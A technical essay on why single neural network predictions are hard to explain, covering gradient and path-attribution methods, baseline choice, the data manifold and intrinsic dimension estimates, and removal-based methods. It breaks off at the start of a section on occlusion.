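# Why a Single Neural Network Prediction Is Hard to Explain: Attributions, Perturbations and the Data Manifold

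## The problem of explaining one prediction from one network

A neural network classifier is a function that takes a list of $d$ numbers, the input features, and returns a score for each class (many papers call this score a logit). For a 32-by-32-pixel greyscale picture of a handwritten digit, the features are 1,024 brightness values, and the network returns ten scores, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The prediction is the class with the highest score. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts the weights, the function's internal numbers, until the predictions are mostly right on a large set of examples. It does not produce reasons for those predictions, so if a network labels a chest X-ray as pneumonia and a doctor asks why, someone has to construct an answer afterwards.

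A post-hoc explanation of a prediction is one that people compute after training, from a network that was not designed to explain itself. It is usually an attribution, a list of $d$ numbers meant to show how much each feature contributed to the prediction. For an image, a heat map of the attribution over the pixels is called a saliency map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, treats attribution as one narrow task within explanation, which also includes rules, similar examples and descriptions of inputs that would have led to another outcome. Attribution methods usually work on a class's score rather than its probability, because the probability also changes whenever another class's score changes.

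### The easy case

Attribution has an exact solution for linear models, which multiply each feature by a fixed weight, add up the products and add a constant:

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

A hypothetical lender scores each applicant as 0.5 times income (in tens of thousands), minus 2 times the number of missed payments, plus 1. An applicant who earns 60,000 and has missed one payment scores 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. Income unambiguously contributes 3 and the missed payment −2, because neither feature changes the effect of the other. The input gradient, the vector of rates at which the score changes as each feature changes slightly, is (0.5, −2) for every applicant.

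Even here, the figures 3 and −2 depend on the choice of baseline, the reference input with which the applicant is compared. These figures use a baseline of someone with no income and no missed payments, whose score is 1. If the baseline is instead an average applicant (50,000, half a missed payment, score 2.5), each attribution becomes the weight times the difference from the baseline, $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, which gives 0.5 for income and −1 for the missed payment. With either baseline, the attributions sum to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline, a property called completeness. A baseline can also be a distribution of inputs, in which case the average score over that distribution replaces the score at the single baseline.

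There is no special reason to use zero as the baseline. Suppose a linear model uses temperature, with weight $w$. A 20-degree day contributes $20w$ in Celsius and about $293w$ in kelvin, but the model's constant term changes to offset the difference, so the predictions stay the same. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* describes the same effect in image networks. Kindermans and colleagues added one fixed shift to every image and altered the first layer of the network to cancel it. The original and altered networks made the same predictions and had the same gradients, but the explanations changed.

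### What a deep network takes away

A deep network alternates linear layers with a simple non-linear step. In many networks that step is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so each internal unit is either on or off for a given input. As long as no unit switches, the whole network is a linear function whose weights are the input gradient. When the input changes enough to switch a unit, a different linear function applies. The input space therefore consists of regions, each with its own weights and constant, and $n$ units allow up to $2^n$ on-off patterns.

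Two features and one unit are enough to show the trouble. *Saliency Maps* borrows an example from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje that amounts to this network:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

When the two features sum to less than 1, the unit is on and the score is $x_1 + x_2$. When they sum to 1 or more, the unit is off and the score stays at 1, which is called saturation. At the input (1, 1), the regional weights are (0, 0) and the regional constant is 1. Multiplying each weight by its feature value and adding the constant gives the right score, but all of it comes from the constant and none from the features. Yet the features matter together, since the score would be 0 if both were 0. The zero weights correctly describe the flat region around (1, 1), but the baseline (0, 0) lies in another region with different weights. Setting one feature to 0 at a time doesn't reveal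 the features' effect either, since (0, 1) and (1, 0) also score 1.

### Four things that "why this output?" can mean

The weights of a linear model determine the answer to every reasonable version of the question, but in the two-feature network, different versions have different answers at (1, 1).

Someone may want to know what slight change to the input would alter the score. The input gradient measures this, and here it shows that no slight change would.

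Another question is how much each feature contributes to the score relative to a baseline. If the baseline is (0, 0), the score differs by 1, and half each is the natural split because the two features play identical roles. If the baseline is (1, 0), its score is already 1, so there is no difference to divide. Molnar's chapter separates attribution methods into gradient-only methods, which show how the score responds to a change in a pixel, and path-attribution methods, which divide the difference between the image's score and a reference image's score.

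An applicant whom a lender has refused probably wants to know instead which realistic change would flip the output. An input altered to flip the output is called a counterfactual input. If a score above 0.5 means yes, the closest input that gives a no lies just past (0.25, 0.25). Its usefulness depends on what the features represent. If the first feature is fixed at 1 and the second cannot go below zero, no available change flips the answer.

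Finally, "why" can mean "what computation produced this output?" In the small network, the full computation can be written in one line: the unit received −1, the ReLU replaced it with 0, and the output layer subtracted 0 from 1. For a network with millions of weights, the equivalent list is too long for anyone to read, so researchers who take this approach look for a smaller set of internal features that produced the output.

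None of the four questions is about cause and effect outside the network. If the applicant's income actually rose, missed payments might fall too, but changing only the income figure in the network's input leaves out that effect. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which studies rarely state.

### What the network and the input leave open

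The network gives a score for every possible list of $d$ numbers, and the input is one such list. Neither determines which of the four questions to ask or, for an attribution against a baseline, which baseline to use. Sarpong and Commey list the usual candidates: all zeros, the average of the data, samples from the training set, or something suited to the material, such as a blurred copy of a photograph or a paraphrase of a sentence. In the linear formula, a feature that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of zero, so a black baseline gives no credit to black pixels, even when the black parts of a picture identify the object. Sarpong and Commey conclude, "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." They also cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues across six methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction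 was below 0.5.

There is also no known right answer to check an attribution against. Molnar ran several methods on a photograph of a dog beside a book, which a standard image network had labelled "greyhound" with 35% probability. Two gradient-based maps highlighted the dog and some areas around the book. A third method, Grad-CAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer, highlighted only the area of the book. Grad-CAM seems to have failed, but the network may have relied on that area. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what the network computes, and a heat map that looks sensible to a person may not be very faithful.

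The set of realistic inputs is also missing. Nearly all lists of 1,024 brightness values look like static, but the network assigns scores to them just as it does to digits. Its weights do not specify which inputs are realistic, and what other digits look like cannot be inferred from a single digit. The question about a realistic change depends on this set, and so do other explanations when their method compares the input with an unrealistic one.

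### The data manifold

The standard description of the set of realistic inputs is geometric. Suppose the two features of the small network are readings from two thermometers in the same room that always agree. All realistic inputs then lie on the diagonal line $x_1 = x_2$. Moving along this line gives another possible pair of readings, but moving off it gives a pair that could not occur. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), which come from setting one feature to zero, are well away from the line.

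With images, the line becomes a curved sheet with more dimensions. Making a digit slightly thicker, leaning it a little further or shifting it to the left gives another plausible digit. Changing each pixel at random by the same small amount instead gives a speckled digit. The data manifold is the low-dimensional set near which realistic inputs are assumed to lie. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) defines a $k$-dimensional manifold as a subset of $d$-dimensional space that looks like ordinary $k$-dimensional space close up. The tangent space at an input is the flat $k$-dimensional space of directions in which a short step stays close to the manifold. Directions at right angles to the tangent space are off-manifold, as are inputs that lie away from the sheet.

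Bordt and colleagues hold that an attribution is more meaningful the more of it lies in the tangent space. To measure this they project the attribution $E$ onto the tangent space and divide lengths:

$$\text{tangent fraction} = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{proj}\, E \rVert}{\lVert E \rVert}$$

The result runs from 0, for a vector at right angles to the tangent space, to 1, for a vector inside it. Even a random vector scores above 0 on average. Suppose we rotate the coordinate axes so that the first $k$ of them span the tangent space. The squares of all $d$ coordinates of a random unit vector sum to 1, and no axis is special, so each square is $1/d$ on average. The first $k$ squares then sum to about $k/d$, and the projection has a length of about $\sqrt{k/d}$. For a 10-dimensional manifold in a space of 1,024 pixels, this is about 0.1. An attribution method is systematically related to the data only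 if its average tangent fraction is clearly above this value. The random value depends on the image size, and it fell to 0.012 when Bordt and colleagues enlarged the same digits to 256 by 256 pixels, which left the manifold's dimension at 10.

### Do data lie near a manifold?

The manifold hypothesis is that real data, such as natural images, lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) call it controversial but repeat two informal arguments for it from a textbook by Goodfellow and others. One is that small changes in brightness or contrast connect each image to many similar ones. The other is that pixels drawn at random hardly ever form a picture.

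They also estimated $k$, the intrinsic dimension of the data, from the distances between a data point and its nearest neighbours. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours inside it on a line, multiplies the number by four on a surface, and multiplies it by $2^k$ in $k$ dimensions. The more dimensions there are, the more similar the distances to the nearest neighbours become, and the estimator calculates $k$ from the ratios of those distances. With different numbers of neighbours, it gave 7 to 13 for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, 13 to 26 for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose pictures contain 150,528 numbers each. As a check, the team generated pictures of dogs using an image generator with only ten free inputs, and the estimates settled near 10.

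That check covers low dimensions, and the estimator does much worse in high ones. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) compares the estimator with a new method on artificial image sets of known dimension. The new method trains a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. Very close to the manifold, the correction that removes the noise points back toward the manifold at right angles to it. The method collects many such corrections around one image and counts the independent directions among them. This count gives the number of off-manifold directions, and the remaining directions are tangent to the manifold.

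| Image set | True dimension | Nearest-neighbour estimate | Diffusion-model estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blobs | 10 | about 9 | 12 |
| Gaussian blobs | 100 | 35 to 40 | 98 |
| Squares | 100 | 34 to 38 | 100 |
| MNIST digits | unknown | 13 to 14 | 152 |

The estimate of 152 is for the digit 9, the highest of the ten digits; the estimate for the digit 1 is 66. Another diffusion-based method, from *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (2024), gives an MNIST average of about 130, but its usual procedure failed to give sensible values with the more powerful networks that larger images require. The same paper points out that dimension depends on the scale at which one views the data, which a better estimator would not change. The surface of a thin doughnut is two-dimensional close up but looks like a one-dimensional ring from far away.

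The older methods also disagree with each other. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight of them on the MNIST images of the digit 1 and got values from about 8 to 85. On photographs of a sculpted face that vary only in camera position and lighting, where the accepted answer is 3, the values ran from 3.5 to 26. All of these estimates are far below the pixel count, so that part of the hypothesis has held up. But $k$ is uncertain by a factor of ten, which makes the random-vector benchmark uncertain too. For an ordinary MNIST image of 784 pixels, the random tangent fraction is 0.13 if $k = 13$ and 0.44 if $k = 152$. Bordt and colleagues avoid the problem in their 10-dimensional example by generating the digits themselves, so they know $k$ exactly. For real photographs, *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) describes low dimension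 as "an empirical and conjectural premise", and adds that images concentrate near such a set rather than exactly on it.

*Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) proposes that images lie on several separate manifolds of different dimensions, roughly one per class, rather than on a single sheet. The researchers argue that any 2 can be deformed into any other 2 through a series of 2s, but that halfway between a 2 and an 8 there are shapes that are neither. Their test relies on a theorem that a generator that transforms connected noise continuously cannot produce disconnected data. They trained one generator per class, with the same total computing budget as a single generator for the whole set, and scored the realism of the samples (lower is better). Splitting by class improved the score from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 146.7 to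 133.3 on CIFAR-10, while splitting at random made it worse. The evidence is weak on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, because the random split did better than the split by class and the estimated dimension hardly varied between classes. On CIFAR-100 the split by class did much worse than the single generator, which the researchers attribute to having too few images per class.

If they are right about the other sets, any gradual change from a 2 to an 8 must pass through unrealistic, off-manifold images. This is a problem for explanations that require a realistic change.

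Text is a harder case than images. A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each as a vector called an embedding. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested whether these vectors lie on a smooth manifold. They counted how many other tokens fall within a growing radius of each token. On a smooth manifold, the logarithm of the count plotted against the logarithm of the radius is a straight line whose slope is the manifold's dimension, so a significant bend is evidence against such a manifold. They found bends at roughly one token in a thousand: 68 of 50,257 in GPT2, 54 of 50,254 in Pythia6.9B, 33 of 32,016 in Llemma7B and 40 of 32,016 in Mistral7B. These are enough to reject a single smooth manifold, although the test cannot show that the embeddings are well behaved around the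 remaining tokens. A strongly curved manifold could also produce the bends, because the test is valid only below a radius that depends on the curvature, and the researchers had to estimate that radius by inspecting plots.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026) object in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that a vocabulary is a finite set of points and therefore has dimension zero. Moving slightly from one token towards another does not produce a third possible text, so for language the tangent space is at best an idealisation.

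### The data and the network's picture of the data

The token result is also about embeddings, which are weights set by training, while the image results are about data such as MNIST digits, which exist independently of any network. Robinson and colleagues found quite different irregularities in Llemma7B and Mistral7B, even though the two models use the same tokens, which suggests that the difference comes from training and not from language.

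The same distinction applies further inside a network. Each layer turns the data manifold into a new set of internal vectors, and several research groups have estimated the dimension of these sets. They mostly report that it rises in the early layers and falls in the later ones. Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true dimension can only stay the same or fall, because the layers of nearly all networks stretch distances by at most a fixed factor. A map of that kind can fold or flatten a sheet but cannot turn a line into a surface. The estimates seem instead to follow how widely the vectors spread over different directions, which changes from layer to layer for other reasons.

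Measuring the network's internal vectors is therefore a poor way to tell which images are realistic. To find the tangent space at a given image, Bordt and colleagues train a separate network, an autoencoder, which learns to compress images into a few numbers and rebuild them. They compute the tangent directions from the part that rebuilds the images. They are thus measuring against the manifold that the autoencoder learned from many images, including its errors.

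## The view that the gradient explains the decision

On one view of explanation, the input gradient already answers the question of why a network gave its output. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed it as a general method for classifiers. If $p(x)$ is the probability that a classifier gives to the positive class, their explanation of its decision on an input $x_0$ is

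$$\eta(x_0) = \nabla p(x)\,\big|_{x = x_0}$$

A positive entry in the gradient means that a small increase in the feature would raise the probability. In 2013, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied the idea to deep image networks, using the class score instead of the probability. A forward pass computes the score, and a backward pass then applies the chain rule layer by layer from the score down to the pixels. Training already uses the same backward pass to find derivatives for the weights, so the method takes little extra computation.

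### The case for the derivative

The gradient's main attraction is that it requires only the network and the input. Nobody has to choose a baseline or train a model of realistic images, so two people who compute the gradient get the same list. In a ReLU network, the list contains the exact weights of the linear function that applies in the input's region. Two networks that give the same scores for every input also have the same gradients, however they were built, a property known as implementation invariance. Baehrens and colleagues add that the method works for wrong predictions as well as right ones, because it uses the classifier's output rather than the true label.

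Their best evidence comes from chemistry. They trained a classifier on 2,000 compounds to predict whether a compound causes mutations in DNA, describing each compound by how many times each of 142 molecular substructures appeared in it. They then computed the gradient for 4,512 other compounds. The substructures included ten already known to cause mutations and five known to counteract them. Overall, the gradients were positive for nine of the ten and negative for all five. The exception was a substructure that very few of the compounds contained.

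The gradients also reflected an exception to a general rule. Epoxides, substructures with a three-membered ring, usually make a compound mutagenic, but chemists have known since 1983 that they don't have this effect in steroids. The epoxide gradient was just below zero for almost all steroids with epoxides and positive for almost all other compounds with them. A ranking of features over the whole dataset, the usual form of explanation at the time, would have hidden this difference.

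This is good evidence that gradients can recover real structure, but the conditions were favourable. The classifier was a Gaussian process, which is a smooth function, and each feature had its own chemical meaning. A deep network's function is much less smooth, and a single pixel means very little on its own.

### Why gradient maps look like noise

The gradient of a deep image network, drawn as a saliency map, usually looks speckled, with the object only faintly visible. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied a possible cause while investigating why very deep networks are hard to train. They built networks that map one number to another, with 200 ReLU units per layer and random weights, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one input to the next. With 24 layers, it resembled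 white noise, and the gradient at one input gave almost no information about the gradient at the next.

The explanation involves counting paths. The gradient at an input is a sum over all the routes from the input to the output, where each route contributes the product of the weights along it and counts only if all of its units are on. When the weights are random, the products for different routes are uncorrelated. The gradients at two inputs are therefore correlated only through the routes that are on for both. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input turns on half the units in every layer and that two inputs have a quarter of the units on in common. Of the routes that are on for one input, each layer then leaves only half on for the other, and after $L$ layers the correlation is

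$$\text{plain network: } \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{L} \qquad\qquad \text{residual network: } \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{L}$$

A residual network adds each layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the layer. That part is the same for both inputs. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance of the gradient by 1 + 1 = 2 and the covariance by 1 + ½ = 1.5, which multiplies the correlation by ¾. At 24 layers, the correlation is about one 17-millionth for the plain network and one thousandth for the residual one. Most residual networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values across a batch of inputs. With it, the correlation falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers. For a 100-layer residual network of this kind, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the network also shrinks each layer's contribution to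 a tenth.

Convolutional networks with up to 50 layers showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10 photographs. However, the theory covers only untrained networks with random weights. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering but leave open how. Their result also concerns gradients at different inputs, so it can explain why the saliency map for a picture may not hold for a slightly different picture. It does not explain the speckle within a single map, where adjacent pixels disagree. Another explanation, that much of the gradient points off the data manifold, is central to the manifold view.

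If the gradient fluctuates around a stable trend, averaging should reveal the trend. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds random noise to the input, computes the gradient, repeats this $n$ times with fresh noise and takes the mean:

$$\text{SmoothGrad}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input $x$, which usually gives cleaner maps. But this average estimates the gradient of a blurred function, the mean score over a cloud of inputs around $x$, rather than the gradient of the network itself. Unlike the plain gradient, SmoothGrad also requires someone to choose the width of the cloud, $\sigma$, and it relies on noisy copies that are nearly all off-manifold.

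### From rates to shares of the score

Averaging over a small cloud does little about saturation. A one-feature version of the earlier saturated network is

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The score equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, even though only the feature could have raised the score from 0 at the baseline $x' = 0$. SmoothGrad gives about 0.16 with $\sigma = 1$, which is the chance that a noisy copy of the input falls below 1, and practically zero with $\sigma = 0.25$.

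Baehrens and colleagues recognise that their explanation is a vector of zeros at the centre of a cluster of data, where the probability of the class peaks. They suggest using second derivatives there, which give the most influential direction but not which way to move along it. Where the function is completely flat, they accept that no derivative gives a meaningful explanation.

A simple attempt to turn rates into contributions is Input × Gradient, which multiplies each entry of the gradient by the value of the feature:

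$$A_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

For a linear model, multiplying the gradient by the input gives $w_i x_i$, the contribution of each feature relative to a baseline of zero. For a ReLU network whose units have no constant terms, these attributions sum exactly to the score. If the units have constant terms, the attributions sum to the score minus the constant of the linear region that contains the input. In the saturated example, that constant is the whole score, and the attribution is 2 × 0 = 0.

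Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, collects gradients all the way from the baseline to the input:

$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

In practice, one chooses a baseline $x'$ and computes the gradient at evenly spaced points on the straight line from $x'$ to $x$. The attribution is the average of these gradients multiplied by the difference between input and baseline. In the example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the entire difference in score.

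### The axioms and what completeness provides

Because there is no right answer to check attributions against, Sundararajan and colleagues argued for their method from properties that any reasonable attribution should have. One is implementation invariance. Another is sensitivity, which requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and have different scores, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient fails this at $x = 2$. Symmetry requires equal attributions for two features that are interchangeable in the function and have equal values in both the input and the baseline.

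The method also satisfies completeness, meaning that the attributions sum to the difference in score between the input and the baseline. Sensitivity follows, because features that equal their baseline values get zero, so if only one feature differs, it must receive the whole difference. Completeness also makes each attribution an amount of score, so one can compare the total for a dog's pixels with the total for a book's. If the attributions don't sum to the difference in score, the calculation used too few points.

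Completeness does not determine how to divide the total, however. A path $\gamma$ from the baseline to the input, straight or not, gives the attributions

$$A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt$$

and these always sum to the difference in score. In the earlier network with two interchangeable features, the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each feature ½. A path that first raises feature one to 1 and then feature two gives them 1 and 0, because the score has saturated by the time the second feature changes. The opposite order gives 0 and 1. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight path is the only one that satisfies symmetry for every function, and this is the main argument for using it.

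### Two methods that work through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation, from Bach and colleagues in 2015, starts with the score of the chosen class and passes it back through the network, dividing it among the units of each layer until it reaches the features. In the basic rule, unit $j$ with relevance $s_j$ gives its input $i$ a share in proportion to that input's contribution:

$$s_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ij}\,x_i}{\sum_k w_{kj}\,x_k}\; s_j$$

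Sarpong and Commey note that a common variant coincides with Input × Gradient on ReLU networks without constants. With constants, the rule as written here can violate implementation invariance. For example, suppose two networks both compute $x_1 + x_2$, but one adds the features directly, while the other first computes $x_1 + 1$ and $x_2$, then adds these and subtracts 1. At (1, 1), both give a score of 2. In the first network, the rule splits this score into 1 and 1. In the second, the intermediate values are 2 and 1, so the rule splits the score into 4/3 and 2/3.

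Grad-CAM takes its derivatives at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. This layer outputs a stack of small grids, each recording where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes the derivative of the class score with respect to every cell, averages the derivatives over each grid to get that grid's weight, and forms the weighted sum of the grids. It then sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. A typical grid has 7 by 7 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so the maps are coarse, smooth blobs without speckle. Their values do not sum to the score. Enlarging the grid matches each cell to the pixels beneath it, although in a deep network a cell usually depends on a much wider area.

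### When the data shift and the baseline does not

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) ran the fixed-shift experiment, mentioned earlier as a problem with zero baselines, in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They trained a small network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), reaching 98.3% accuracy. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and changed the constants in the first layer to compensate. For a shift $m$ and a first-layer unit with weights $w$ and constant $b$, the new constant $b - w^{\top}m$ cancels the shift exactly.

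The shift did not affect the plain gradients, but it changed Input × Gradient, relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline. Integrated Gradients stayed the same when the baseline was a uniform image with the lowest pixel value in the data. Kindermans and colleagues then replaced the constant shift with a checkerboard pattern, which appeared in the attribution maps for every Integrated Gradients baseline they tried. They conclude that methods should have "input invariance", meaning that their explanations should not change when the data changes in a way that has no effect on the model.

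Integrated Gradients has a good defence against this. Its attributions depend on the difference $x - x'$ and on the gradients between the two points, and neither changes if the baseline moves by $m$ along with the data. In the shifted encoding, zero means white instead of black, so keeping the baseline at zero compares the input with a white image. In the checkerboard encoding, the old black image becomes a checkerboard, so a uniform image is no longer the same baseline.

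But this defence requires someone to know which numbers stand for black, and the network does not supply that information. One attribution method, PatternAttribution, passed both versions of the test. It finds its reference point from the covariance of the training data, so it relies on more than the network and the input.

### The choice of baseline

Even with a consistent encoding, the choice of baseline can determine the result. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) shows a photograph of dark jets that a modern image network classifies. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the jets hardly any attribution.

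One reply is that the baseline is part of the question. "Why is this score higher than the score of a black image?" and "Why is it higher than the score of an average photograph?" are both legitimate questions, and they need not have the same answer. This is a fair reply for someone who has a comparison in mind, but it doesn't help someone who only wants to know why the network produced its output.

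Others try to make the choice of baseline less arbitrary. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) reviews several attempts. Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, usually drawn from the data. In particle physics, Bardhan and colleagues obtained more meaningful attributions by averaging over recorded background events than by using a baseline of zeros. Both approaches use a set of realistic inputs. Tan's proposal stays closer to the original view because it defines the absence of information by the network's output. The baseline should be an input for which the network gives every class the same probability.

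### The straight path

The line between baseline and input is also questionable. With a black baseline, it consists of darkened copies of the picture, and with another photograph as the baseline, it consists of double exposures of the two. These images may be unlike anything in the training data, yet their gradients get the same weight as those near the picture. Because of saturation, they may even contribute more to the result. In an example from Martino and Tschiatschek, the network's probabilities barely changed along most of the line but changed sharply close to the baseline, so most of the difference in score came from inputs that looked more like the baseline than the picture.

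Someone who holds the gradient view can correctly answer that the network has a definite score at every point on the line and that the integral accurately reflects those scores. But this does not explain why we should prefer this line to other paths that also satisfy completeness. Symmetry singles out the line only if the same rule has to work for every function. For a particular network, other paths may also treat interchangeable features equally. Some researchers therefore choose a path that stays near the data, which belongs to the manifold view, while others derive the path from the network.

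### Paths defined by the network

Salek and Enguehard's method, Geodesic Integrated Gradients, looks for the path of least resistance. They measure the length of a path by how much the score changes along it, counting rises and falls alike:

$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \big|\nabla f(\gamma(t))\cdot\gamma'(t)\big|\,dt$$

and they integrate gradients along the shortest path, the geodesic. The aim is to prevent large positive and negative attributions that cancel in the sum. They call this no-cancellation completeness: the absolute values of the attributions should sum to the absolute difference in score. They also state a theorem that, under mild conditions, a path has this property if and only if it is a geodesic.

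The theorem cannot be right as stated. In the linear lending example, an income of 60,000 contributes 3 and one missed payment contributes −2. The gradient is constant, so every path from the zero baseline gives these contributions. Their absolute values sum to 5, but the score differs by only 1, so the property rules out the correct answer in the one case where everyone agrees on it. The definition of length also gives the same minimal length to every path along which the score never falls. In the saturated two-feature network, the three paths described earlier therefore tie for shortest, although they give different attributions of (½, ½), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

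In practice, the method only loosely approximates this definition. With few features, it links sampled points into a graph, weights each link by its length times the size of the gradient along it, and finds the path with the lowest total weight. For images, it starts with points on the straight line and moves them away from steep regions, with a penalty for moving them too far.

The experiments are therefore more informative than the theorem. Salek and Enguehard explained predictions for 100 photographs from the Pascal VOC set, masked the highest-ranked pixels and measured the fall in the probability of the predicted class. The average fall across different amounts of masking was 0.27 for their method, 0.21 for Integrated Gradients and 0.16 for a random ranking. Input × Gradient also reached 0.21, so integrating along a straight line brought no gain on this measure. Their method took about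 840 seconds per image, while Integrated Gradients took about one second. The results have no confidence intervals.

FRInGe adopts the idea of defining the baseline in terms of probabilities. It starts from the picture and follows a route from the network's current class probabilities to equal probabilities for all classes. The square roots of a set of probabilities give a point on a sphere of radius 1, because their squares sum to 1. The route is the shortest arc between the points for the current and equal probabilities. At each of several waypoints along the arc, FRInGe uses the network's derivatives to alter the picture so that the probabilities move towards the next waypoint, with limits on the size of each step. Two further terms keep the altered picture and the changes to it spatially smooth. The method accumulates gradients along the resulting path of pictures, and the baseline is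 whichever picture the path ends on.

Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six ImageNet networks. Their main measure, MAS insertion, starts from a blurred picture and restores pixels in order of attribution. A method scores well if the class probability rises early and if the rise matches the size of the attributions restored so far. FRInGe had the best average score on five of the six networks.

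| Network | Integrated Gradients | Geodesic Integrated Gradients | FRInGe without smoothing | FRInGe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.443 | 0.453 | 0.399 | 0.597 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.516 | 0.523 | 0.477 | 0.648 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.577 | 0.567 | 0.554 | 0.679 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.588 | 0.588 | 0.581 | 0.691 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.673 | 0.647 | 0.681 | 0.761 |
| VGG-19 | 0.479 | 0.487 | 0.413 | 0.588 |

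Geodesic Integrated Gradients hardly differs from Integrated Gradients in this table. It did better on simpler measures that consider only the order of the pixels, beating Integrated Gradients on all four ResNets and on Inception-v3. Martino and Tschiatschek tested the sizes of the attributions by adding small random changes to the pictures and comparing the score changes that the attributions predicted with the actual ones. On the same five networks, the average squared error was in the thousands for Geodesic Integrated Gradients and below 0.25 for Integrated Gradients. At least in this implementation, Geodesic Integrated Gradients ranked pixels usefully but did not measure their contributions.

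FRInGe's lead also calls for caution. The researchers tuned its settings on some of the images later used for evaluation. BlurIG, which integrates along a path of increasingly blurred pictures, was the best of the outside methods on the order-only measures, but the test also uses blurring, which may have favoured it. FRInGe took 5 to 22 times as long as Integrated Gradients with 300 steps. Completeness held only loosely on some networks, with an average error of 1% of the score difference on ResNet-18 but 42% on ResNet-50.

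The column without smoothing matters most for the gradient view. Without smoothing, FRInGe scores below ordinary Integrated Gradients on every network except Inception-v3. A simpler version that follows the same waypoints without the special geometry scores slightly better than unsmoothed FRInGe on all six networks. The researchers tuned these versions separately, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but it suggests that most of FRInGe's advantage comes from the smoothing. The smoothing terms encode the assumption that natural images vary gradually from pixel to pixel, which the researchers took from their knowledge of images rather than from the network.

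## The view that removing parts of the input explains the decision

One can also change part of the input and run the network again, instead of computing a derivative. If covering the dog in a photograph makes the score for "greyhound" drop sharply, the dog was a reason for the prediction. On this view, a part of the input explains the output to the extent that removing it changes the output.

This approach avoids several problems with derivatives. It measures the effect of a change, so it works even when the function is jagged, and the change can be large enough to leave a flat region where the gradient is zero. The user only has to submit inputs and read outputs, so the approach also works for tree ensembles, which have no useful gradients, and for commercial models whose weights are secret. The user can also choose parts that mean something to people, such as a word or the dog's head,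 instead of single pixels. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identify the reasoning with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which scientists use to find a cause by comparing two cases that are alike in every circumstance but one.

### Three choices behind 26 methods

Covert and colleagues show that each of 26 methods can be described by three choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the results. Removal might mean setting pixels to zero or blurring them. The behaviour is usually the score or probability of one class, though some methods use the prediction error.

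These two choices define a function $v(S)$, the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), a shorter account of the framework, notes that every removal method uses such a function. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ sets, or about $10^{15}$ for a picture divided into 50 regions. Nobody could compute or read that many outputs, so each method also needs a way to reduce a sample of them to one number per feature or a short list of features. The three choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues created more than 60 new methods by recombining them.

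### Occlusion

The simplest method is occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced for image networks in 2014. They moved a grey square across the picture and recorded how far the class score fell at each position. If $N$ is the full set of features, the attribution of feature $i$ is

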